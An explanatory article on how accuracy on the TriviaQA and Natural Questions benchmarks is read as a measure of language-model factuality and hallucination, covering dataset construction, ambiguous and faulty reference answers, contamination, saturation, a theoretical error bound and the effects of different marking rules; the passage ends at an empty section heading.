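# Question-Answering Accuracy as a Measure of Factuality and Hallucination in Language Models

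## The two question sets and why their scores are read as measures of factuality

Question-answering accuracy is the share of a set of factual questions that a language model answers correctly. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold conversations. Researchers have measured accuracy on two question sets, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), for years, and were still using both in November 2026. Most of the questions have short answers, such as a name or a date. Many people read a high score as evidence that a model is factual, and a low score as evidence that it hallucinates, or makes things up.

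Both question sets began as tests of reading, not truthfulness. A program received a question and a document and had to find the answer in the document. Researchers later removed the documents, which changed what a wrong answer meant.

### Where the questions came from

The questions in Natural Questions are queries people typed into Google. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started with anonymised queries of eight words or more that several users had sent within a short period. They kept queries that fitted certain patterns, such as opening with "who", "when" or "where" followed by particular verb forms, and dropped any without a Wikipedia page in Google's top five results. About 50 annotators then worked through the question-page pairs, spending an average of 80 seconds on each.

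An annotator first judged, without seeing the page, whether the question was a clear request for facts. If it was, the annotator looked on the page for a "long answer", usually a paragraph, containing everything needed to answer the question. Inside that passage the annotator then marked a "short answer" if there was one, which could be a name, a few other words, or a yes or no. For the question "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer, from Booth's Wikipedia page, is "jet-black". Annotators found a long answer for only 49% of the examples and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. The public release has 307,373 training examples and 7,830 development examples, which researchers use to check a system while building it. The team held back another 7,842 as a hidden test.

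The questions in *TriviaQA* were written by people who already knew the answers. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected the questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searched for documents that contained the answers. They sent each question to Bing, downloaded the top ten pages after removing trivia sites, added Wikipedia articles on the people and things mentioned in the question, and discarded every document that lacked the answer. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs and 662,659 documents. They also released an unfiltered collection of 110,495 pairs for other kinds of question-answering research.

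The questions average 14 words and often contain several clues. One describes the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt in the Second World War to capture islands in the Aegean, and asks which "acclaimed 1961 commando film" it inspired. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. In a sample of 200 question-answer pairs, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For answers of that type, the marking also accepts aliases listed by Wikipedia, such as a person's alternative name.

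### Taking the documents away

In the original version of Natural Questions, a program receives the question and an entire Wikipedia page, so a wrong answer about the colour of Booth's hair is an error in reading that page. TriviaQA also tested how well programs read supplied documents. The best program that Joshi and colleagues tried answered about 40% of the questions correctly from the Wikipedia documents, compared with about 80% for a human reader.

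Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, wanted to train a system to search all of Wikipedia for its own evidence. They needed questions without documents attached, so they reduced each example to a question and a list of reference answers, the answers a benchmark accepts as correct. They kept only the questions from Natural Questions that had a short answer, and discarded answers longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) because longer answers tend to look like snippets of text. They counted a system's answer as correct if it equalled a reference answer after minor clean-up such as lowercasing, a rule known as exact match.

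The official test sets were hidden, so Lee and colleagues tested on the original development sets, using 3,610 questions for Natural Questions and 11,313 for TriviaQA. They used less than half of the 7,830 Natural Questions development examples because they kept only questions that can be answered in a few words. They dropped questions such as "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", which has a paragraph for an answer but no short one.

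Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, then removed access to Wikipedia as well. They used T5, a family of Google language models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They trained each model further on a set's training questions, then had it answer the test questions without consulting anything. They called this "closed-book question answering", after exams for which students have to memorise the material.

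Accuracy rose with model size, from 25.9% for the smallest model to 32.6% for the largest on Natural Questions, and from 23.8% to 42.3% on TriviaQA. The best version, which had extra training in restoring names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia sentences, reached 35.2% and 51.9%. It answered from memory, yet scored only about six points lower on each set than the strongest system in the comparison that could look things up, which reached 41.5% and 57.9%.

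Roberts and colleagues asked how much knowledge a model stores, and the scores are well suited to that question. They did not offer the scores as a measure of honesty or reliability, and they noted that the tasks mainly test "trivia"-style knowledge. But they also observed that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure", and the later reading of the scores as a measure of factuality understandably grew out of that remark. A closed-book test gives the model no document to misread, so its wrong answers come from its own parameters.

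### Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination

Factuality is the agreement of a model's statements with facts about the world. Faithfulness is their agreement with a document or instruction given to the model. The reading tests require faithfulness to a page, and the closed-book tests require factuality. Hallucination has the least settled meaning of the three terms. For chat models it usually means a plausible false or unsupported statement presented as true, but some researchers use it more broadly. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) counts factual errors, reasoning mistakes and inconsistencies as hallucinations.

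Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for a narrower meaning of "hallucination". They distinguish a factuality error, which contradicts facts about the world, from a hallucination, which is inconsistent with what the model had access to. A hallucination is "extrinsic" if the output is inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the input, such as a document the user supplied.

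Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. A user asks in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers Tokyo, 2021. This is false, since the Paris games had happened by then, but it agrees with the training data, so they call it a factuality error and not a hallucination. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place, the answer "Paris" is true but is still a hallucination, because it contradicts the input. If a model describes the collection of novels at a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, the description is an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it.

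Developers should care which kind of false answer a model gave, even if the person who received it does not, because the remedies differ. Bang and colleagues point out that having a model decline to answer when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding to its knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult can supply the missing facts.

The narrow definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. For part of their own benchmark, Bang and colleagues therefore build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The same assumption works fairly well for the two older sets, since every answer in Natural Questions comes from a Wikipedia page and most TriviaQA answers are titles of Wikipedia articles. So a wrong answer will often be a hallucination in the HalluLens sense too. The exceptions are answers that were correct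 at the time of training and answers that repeat a mistake from some other page, because an answer supported anywhere in the training data doesn't count as a hallucination.

### How developers and researchers use the scores

Google's model reports have put question answering under the heading of factuality since at least *Gemini* (2023), which uses "Factuality" as the name for a group of open- and closed-book retrieval and question-answering tasks. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Google models that anyone can download, lists TriviaQA and Natural Questions in a table headed "Factuality, common-sense performance and reasoning". The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, scores 85.5 on TriviaQA and 36.1 on Natural Questions. Those scores are for the model before the further training that makes it a chat model, so they don't directly measure the version people talk to.

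The scores are also hard to compare with older ones. On Natural Questions, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scores less than one point above the best T5 of 2020, but on TriviaQA it scores more than 33 points above. Models are unlikely to have learned much more trivia in five years but almost nothing more about what people ask Google. The test procedure probably explains part of the difference. T5 was trained on tens of thousands of Natural Questions examples and learned the form of answer that is marked correct, while Gemma saw five worked examples in its prompt.

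The meaning of "factuality" has since broadened further. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses the word as a heading for both SimpleQA, a newer set of short questions that tests stored knowledge, and FACTS Grounding, which tests faithfulness to documents. Readers therefore cannot tell from the heading alone which property a score describes.

Amazon's fmeval, a free software library for testing language models, labels the two sets more carefully. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Franceschi and colleagues, 2024) describes both as ready-made closed-book tests of "QA accuracy". A separate "factual knowledge" test has the model complete sentences such as "Berlin is the capital of", and the paper lists tests for hallucination as future additions. Anyone who reports an fmeval QA accuracy score as a hallucination score is therefore adding that interpretation themselves. The Hallucinations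 Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, explicitly uses both sets as tests of hallucination.

Research papers often treat question-answering accuracy as a measure of factuality by definition. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, November 2026) defines hallucination as factual inaccuracy on question-answering benchmarks and measures it by exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers looked for the components that contribute most to story writing in two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and replaced each component's output with its average value. For several of these components, this raised accuracy on the two sets by more than it did for nearly all of 200 randomly chosen components. From this and related experiments, they conclude that creativity and hallucination share mechanisms. They concede that their definition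 is narrow but defend it because it yields a "precise, measurable signal" that they can track across experiments. That is a fair reason for choosing a measure, but the experiments found a change in short-answer accuracy, and the title's use of "hallucinations" depends on treating that accuracy as a proxy for factuality.

Goldshtein and colleagues use a similar rule to train a hallucination detector, with some examples drawn from TriviaQA. They label an answer a hallucination if it does not contain the reference answer, even when it is a refusal.

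### The argument for the proxy

Accuracy on these sets is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. It is more sensibly read as a comparison than as the rate at which a model says false things in general. Of two models, or two versions of one model, the one with the higher accuracy is taken to make fewer false statements. The two sets differ widely as measures of the rate itself. If every answer not marked correct were a false statement, the largest Gemma 3 model would be wrong 14.5% of the time on TriviaQA and 63.9% of the time on Natural Questions. They agree much better on how models compare. The Gemma report gives scores for seven models from two generations, and both sets put all seven in the same order. Both are closed-book tests, though, so their agreement does not establish that the order holds for everything else a model says.

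A model that replies "red" to the question about Booth's hair has confidently made a false statement, which is what people worry about, and a benchmark counts how often this happens across thousands of questions. The count is right only if the reference answers are true and complete, which flaws in the questions can prevent, and if the model has made a statement at all. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a reply of "I don't know" lowers it as much as a falsehood does. Subtracting accuracy from 100% gives the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, only if the model attempts every question.

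Answers to these questions are also easier to check than longer text. To check a biography that a model has written, someone has to split it into separate claims and look each one up. With a reference answer on file, a computer can compare two short strings, and marking all 11,313 TriviaQA questions takes almost no effort. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a study that draws its questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, gives "verifiable ground truth" as a reason for working closed-book, and adds that without documents, only the model's knowledge can explain the result. Easy marking is useful only if it is also accurate, and the assumption is that the comparison reaches the same verdict as a knowledgeable person reading the reply. T5 had learned to output a bare answer, whereas a chat model tends to write sentences by default.

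But reading the scores as measures of factuality depends mostly on the idea that knowledge helps in any format. Few people care about quiz questions for their own sake. They care about the explanations, biographies and advice that a chat model writes, and the score is informative about those only if the model draws on the same stored facts for both. There is some reason to think it does. Bang and colleagues list unseen or limited knowledge among the sources of hallucination, and Roberts and colleagues noticed that T5 made up answers when it was unsure. If gaps in knowledge produce false statements, a model with fewer gaps should make fewer false statements in any kind of writing.

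This step depends on more assumptions than the rest of the argument. First, gaps in knowledge have to be a main cause of false statements, but Bang and colleagues also name noisy training data and modelling errors, and two models with the same gaps may differ in how readily they guess. Second, the facts that quiz writers and Google users asked about have to resemble the facts that come up in conversations with a chat model. Third, a model that gives the right date when asked only for the date has to give it again halfway through a paragraph about something else.

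## Checking the questions and the reference answers

A score on Natural Questions or TriviaQA can understate what a model knows, because ambiguous questions and faulty reference answers can cause true answers to be marked wrong. The score can also be too high if the model has seen the test questions before. Even an accurate score covers only the kind of fact tested, and most of these questions are about well-known things.

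### Questions with several right answers

People type search queries before they know the answer, so they often leave out a detail the answer depends on. Someone who asks Google when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out may not know that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Both dates answer the question, but if the benchmark stores only one, it will mark the other wrong.

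*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) measured how often questions have more than one plausible answer. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the short-answer version of Natural Questions. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, so that every version had a single answer. For the development and test questions, two workers did this independently and a third checked their work. Of the test questions, 44% had a single answer, 24% had two, 16% had three and 16% had four or more.

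Many of the ambiguities are hard to spot without research. One question asks in which season Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*, but they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another asks how many sacks the American footballer Clay Matthews has in his career, but two footballers have that name. In a sample of 100 items, Min and colleagues found that 39% left the event unclear, 23% left the person or thing unclear, and 13% had answers that depended on when someone asked.

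A model can still be marked correct on an ambiguous question if it happens to choose the same reading as the annotator. But annotators often chose different readings from one another. Five of them worked on each test question when Google built the set, and Min and colleagues calculated that any two gave the same answer, word for word, only 49.2% of the time on average. Some of those mismatches are differences in wording, but Min and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity.

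This helps to explain why the largest Gemma 3 model does so much worse on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. The quiz writers behind TriviaQA's questions had one answer in mind and often supplied several clues to it. TriviaQA also stores many more acceptable answers, including aliases. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports an average of 13.7 per question, against 1.2 for Natural Questions. T5 may also have learned from its training examples which readings of a question the annotators tended to choose, an advantage Gemma lacked.

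### Wrong, incomplete and outdated answers

Some reference answers are wrong. *DAPR* (2023), which built a test of document search, checked 1,031 pairs of questions and passages from Natural Questions and discarded 66 of them, about 6%, because the passage that an annotator had marked did not answer the question.

Faulty questions are more common among a system's errors than in the benchmark as a whole. *Progressively Pretrained Dense Corpus Index for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) reports a manual check of 50 Natural Questions items that two search-based systems both got wrong. About 14% of these errors came from faulty annotation and 16% from ambiguous queries. One query asks, in garbled English, who Brazil lost to in the 2014 World Cup. Brazil lost to both Germany and the Netherlands, but the reference answers were incomplete. The percentages are rough because the sample is small,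 but they suggest that about a third of the errors that good systems shared were not clearly errors.

Other reference answers were once correct but are now out of date. "When does the new family guy season come out?" had a correct answer in 2017, and a model trained on newer text will give a newer date. Age is probably the smaller problem, though. *SituatedQA* (2021) collected new answers to Natural Questions queries, with each answer tied to a period of time. Even when that period included 2018, the year Google created the set, the new answers matched the original ones only about 40% of the time.

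Researchers can remove the worst items before testing. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) dropped questions from both sets if their answers change over time or were evidently incorrect. It kept some reference answers known to contain factual errors and marked models against them, so a model can still be penalised for a true statement even on a filtered set.

### Questions that a model has seen before

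Lewis and colleagues measured the overlap between the training and test questions in each set. They drew 1,000 test questions at random from each set and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers. The annotators found a paraphrase with the same answer for 32.5% of the Natural Questions sample and 33.6% of the TriviaQA sample. Most of these pairs differ by a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In Natural Questions, 63.6% of test questions share an answer with at least one training question, as do 71.7% in TriviaQA.

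The overlap had a large effect on T5. One version scored 36.6% on Natural Questions overall, but 77.2% on the repeated questions, 22.2% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 9.4% when the answer was new as well. Lewis and colleagues also built a program that only finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It scored 26.7%, slightly more than BART, a smaller closed-book language model that they had trained on the same questions. Memorised questions don't fully explain T5's fall to 9.4%, because the questions in that last group also tend to have rarer answers. Common answers, such as countries and public figures, are more likely to appear in the training set.

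Developers usually test a chat model on these sets without first training it on their training questions, so the T5 figures do not apply directly. The equivalent concern is contamination, where test items appear in the text the model learned from. TriviaQA is especially vulnerable because its questions and answers were already on trivia websites before the benchmark was built. A closed-book test should measure knowledge such as the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, learned from a source like Wikipedia, but a model that has memorised "jet-black" as the reply to one particular question may know nothing else about Booth.

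Outsiders seldom have the training text, so they must look for indirect signs. An experiment in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) suggests how much training on a benchmark's own questions can help. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on TriviaQA's training questions and rewarded it for correct answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA but only from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

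Ma and Hewitt conclude that the model became better at recalling what it had already stored, and the gain on Natural Questions supports this conclusion. But the gain on TriviaQA was more than twice as large in percentage points, and some of it may come from test questions that repeat training questions. If a new model improves only on TriviaQA, familiarity with the questions explains the gain at least as well as greater knowledge does.

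### How much room is left

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together for it to rank them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, described both TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated. In February 2026, Ma and Hewitt reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on TriviaQA and 57.0% on Natural Questions, or 91.5% and 58.1% when told to think step by step. Their marking was looser than exact match. A second model picked out the answer from each reply, and the reply counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer.

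A model that scores 91.5% on TriviaQA gets 8.5% of the questions wrong, and faulty questions account for some of those errors. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, they could account for more than a third of this model's errors, compared with at most 3 of every 40 errors for a model that scores 60%. A comparison between two models that both score about 91.5% would then depend heavily on how each one happened to answer the faulty questions.

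More than half of the test questions in Natural Questions have several right answers, so a model cannot get close to 100% merely by learning more facts, even though scores appear to leave 42 points of room for improvement. Much of the difficulty lies in guessing which answer the annotator chose, so the low scores do not show that Natural Questions is the harder test of knowledge.

Scores in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, suggest how much saturation can hide differences between models. DeepSeek tested three base models, which have not yet had chat training, on TriviaQA and two newer, harder question sets: SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA, and FACTS Parametric, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

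| Base model | Parameters | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 83.3 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 82.8 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 85.6 | 55.2 | 62.6 |

V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by 2.8 points on TriviaQA and by more than 25 points on each of the two harder sets. V3.2 scores half a point higher than V4-Flash on TriviaQA, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and lower on both harder sets. In Google's own tests, the largest Gemma 3 model, with only 27 billion parameters, scored almost the same on TriviaQA as V4-Pro, but the two models probably haven't learned equally many facts.

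### Well-known facts and rare ones

The harder sets separate these models because they ask about more obscure things. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) found that questions about popular people and things dominate Natural Questions, so they built a set called PopQA to cover less popular ones. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a database that stores each one as a subject, a relationship and an object, such as a film, "director" and a name. They used templates for 16 relationships to turn these facts into about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

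The best model Mallen and colleagues tested, a 2022 version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. Two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, got 15% and 16% of those 4,000 right. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on subjects with more than about 10,000 views a month and barely better on the rest. They suggest that earlier studies found such large benefits from size because those studies asked about popular subjects.

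Models could answer some questions correctly without knowledge of the subject. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high regardless of the subject's popularity, probably because a name often indicates the country. For relationships with few possible answers, such as colour, models often gave the most common answer. Even a score on rare facts can therefore overstate how many of them a model has stored.

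The finding that larger models are little better at recalling rare facts looks dated. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash and was trained on about the same amount of text, and it scores 25 points higher on SimpleQA Verified. Size is not the only influence, since V4-Flash beats the much larger V3.2 on the same benchmark. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 42.3 for a later small model and calls its world knowledge comparable to V4-Pro's, although it scores 13 points lower than V4-Pro on this benchmark.

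### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that accuracy scores reward guessing. They also prove a lower limit on the error rate of a pretrained (base) model, which gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it did not account for questions put to the model or "I don't know" replies.

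The theorem concerns arbitrary facts. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question, so a model cannot work it out from a pattern. Birthdays come close to this. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the model is tested on questions from the same distribution as those in its training data. The training data may include "I don't know" in place of an answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that the assumption about the distribution is unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it does not hold.

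The limit also depends on calibration. In a calibrated model, all the responses that each get more than a certain small probability from the model have the same total probability under the model as in the source of the training data. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because if the two totals differ, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would usually improve its predictions.

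Let *N* be the number of training examples and *s* the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. Let *m* be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ the size of the mismatch in calibration. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

When *N* and *m* are large and the model is well calibrated, the last three terms are small and the error rate is at least about *s*. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this lower limit.

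Birthdays illustrate the theorem. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third term subtracts another 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only one million examples, the minimum falls below 8%, so the simple version of the rule is a good approximation only when there is a great deal of training data.

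Although a model could memorise every fact it has seen once, these facts set the limit because they indicate how many facts it has never seen. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appeared only once, in a single obituary for example, many others did not appear at all. When someone asks for one of those missing birthdays, a calibrated model still gives a date about as often as its training data would, and the date is almost always wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated.

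The limit disappears for widely repeated facts. Most country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so *s* is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Quiz questions and popular searches are mostly about facts of this kind. A model could therefore score above 90% on TriviaQA and still get a fifth or more of birthdays wrong, because the quiz score does not measure *s* for birthdays.

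The theorem doesn't predict how often a chat model will be wrong. Later training can deliberately break calibration by teaching a model to answer "I don't know", and a web search can supply a fact that the model never learned. Rarity is also not the only source of error. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times online, yet models are notorious for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store such facts less reliably than a database of titles would.

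### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Wei and colleagues, at OpenAI, designed SimpleQA to avoid most of these faults. They asked paid trainers to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Trainers could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would answer it, so they had to specify "which city" or "which company". Each question also had to be answerable as of the end of 2023. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

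To make the set difficult, each trainer looked at four OpenAI models' replies to a new question and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. Usually, all four models were versions of GPT-4. The final set has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly.

Wei and colleagues then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third trainer, whose answers disagreed with the reference in 56 cases. Some of these were mistakes by the automatic marking or the trainer, but in 28 cases the question or its reference answer was at fault. They estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty. Even reputable sources conflict on some points, such as the date on which Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

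Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found other weaknesses. Trainers had apparently saved effort by reusing sources and templates, and 119 of the questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Almost a third of all the answers are dates. Haas and colleagues, at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps:

- They kept one question per source document and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664.
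- They dropped 809 whose sources were on websites that restrict the use of their content by AI developers.
- They balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218.
- They removed 145 because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted, and corrected other answers where they could.
- They discarded 73 of the easiest, to keep the test difficult.

They also set an acceptable range for numerical answers, so a model is no longer marked wrong if its figure for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is off by 46 out of more than two million.

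The 145 faulty questions are 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that stage, four times the rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two checks used different standards, but selecting hard questions probably also raised the rate. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues had favoured those that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer seems hard because correct answers to it are marked wrong. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty will collect faulty questions unless someone checks them afterwards.

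Because the questions were selected for difficulty, the scores also do not estimate how often a model is wrong in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 55.3% on SimpleQA Verified describes its performance on questions that earlier models tended to fail. The choice of those earlier models may even affect the ranking. GPT-4o, one of the three that Haas and colleagues used, scored 3.5 points lower on the revised set than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the three, fell by 4.0 and 4.4 points, while the average across all 13 models barely changed.

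The questions and answers in both sets are public, so models may have trained on them. Scores are also getting closer to the maximum. On the original SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues measured 71% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 49% for GPT-5.

Both sets also ask things that hardly anyone wants to know, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18. For FACTS Parametric, Google researchers collected questions that reflect the interests of many users. Wikipedia supports every answer, and each fact either never changes or is tied to a date stated in the question. These questions are closer to what people ask a chat model, but the researchers again kept only those that were difficult for models.

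## Marking the answers of a chat model

Poor marking can make a benchmark's score misleading even if its questions are flawless. A chat model usually replies in sentences, so the marker has to find the answer in the reply, then decide whether it means the same as the reference answer and how to treat the rest of the reply.

### Four marking rules

Suppose the question is "Who discovered penicillin?" and the reference answer is "Alexander Fleming". A chat model replies, "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, when mould killed bacteria in his London laboratory." The name is right but the year is wrong, because Fleming made the discovery in 1928.

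Exact match marks the reply wrong because a 14-word sentence does not equal "Alexander Fleming", even after the clean-up, which converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual measure, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The reply has 14 words, the reference has two, and they share two, so

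F1 = (2 × 2) / (14 + 2) = 0.25.

ROUGE is a family of measures that researchers first used to mark summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order, while ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This reply also scores 0.25 on both measures. Researchers pick a threshold, commonly 0.3 or 0.5, to decide whether a reply counts as correct, and this one scores below both.

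Containment marks a reply correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. The reply here contains "Alexander Fleming", so it passes. "Howard Florey, not Alexander Fleming, discovered penicillin" would also pass, because containment ignores the surrounding words. Goldshtein and colleagues' hallucination labels and Ma and Hewitt's scores both rely on this rule.

A model judge is a language model instructed to decide whether a reply is correct, given the question and the reference answer. It can recognise that "Fleming" means Alexander Fleming and that the sentence about Florey gives a different answer. It would probably mark the reply about 1938 correct, because the question is only about who made the discovery and the reference answer contains no date. The judge may have learned the true date, but its task does not include checking the rest of the reply.

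| Rule | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938." | The full 14-word reply | The full reply with the true date, 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Word overlap, threshold 0.3 | Correct (0.50) | Wrong (0.25) | Wrong (0.25) |
| Containment | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Model judge | Probably correct | Probably correct | Correct |

Correcting the date changes none of the marks. Word overlap rejects the full reply only because of its length, and it accepts the shorter version with the same false date. A model can therefore be marked correct for a sentence that contains a hallucination.

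### How many correct answers exact match misses

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia. The other two were the same closed-book model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, prompted with the question alone or with 64 worked examples as well. Two of the researchers marked each of the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced it, and could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 202 answers, which a third person settled.

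Accuracy rose for every system, by 24 percentage points on average. InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4% when given only the question. When also given worked examples, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, which moved it from second-last place to first. The previous leader, a search-based system called EMDR², rose from 53.2% to 73.1%. The exact-match ranking correlated only weakly with the human ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.23), and the F1 ranking did little better (0.37). InstructGPT's lead of about three points over EMDR² could be chance on 301 questions, but its gains of more than 40 points are too large to be.

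The two InstructGPT scores also show how much exact match depends on format. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases, but the scores differed by 21 points under exact match and by only 4 under human marking. Most of the apparent benefit of the examples came from teaching the model to answer in the format the benchmark required.

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as a reference answer, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 21% were answers to questions that have an open-ended list of possible answers, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Only about 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

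The human scores still do not measure how many replies were free of false statements. Kamalloo and colleagues marked only the part of a long reply that contained the answer, so they would have accepted the reply about penicillin.

### Word overlap can reverse a comparison

Many researchers replaced exact match with ROUGE, which at least gives some credit to a longer reply. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested whether that was good enough. They asked two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions as briefly as possible, and marked the same replies with ROUGE-L (threshold 0.3) and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. These are the results for the 3,610 Natural Questions items:

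| Model | Prompt | Refusals | Accuracy by ROUGE-L | Accuracy by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Question only | 139 | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama | Five examples | 692 | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Mistral | Question only | 72 | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral | Five examples | 117 | 20.9% | 35.8% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised both models' scores under ROUGE but lowered them under the judge. Llama refused 553 more questions, or 15% of the total, which is enough to explain its 14-point fall under the judge. With examples, Llama scored higher than Mistral under ROUGE but lower under the judge. Without examples, Mistral scored 29.0% on TriviaQA under ROUGE and 64.8% under the judge.

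Janiak and colleagues had three people mark each of 200 Mistral replies to Natural Questions to find out whether ROUGE or the judge was closer to human opinion. Each caught 95.7% of the replies that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE's "wrong" marks, compared with 73.6% of the judge's.

These percentages do not apply to replies in general, because Janiak and colleagues chose cases where the two methods disagreed. Some of the cases must have been agreements, though, because otherwise only one method would have caught each false reply and the two catch rates would add up to 100%. The comparison clearly favours the judge, but on this difficult sample about a quarter of the replies it marked wrong were actually correct.

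ROUGE rejects so many true replies mainly because they are long. One reply correctly stated that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and that it came out in 1813, but it scored low because the reference answer was just "1813". Janiak and colleagues found that replies of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true. Short false replies can pass, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 because it shares half its words with the reference answer "24 episodes".

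### How length bias flatters hallucination detectors

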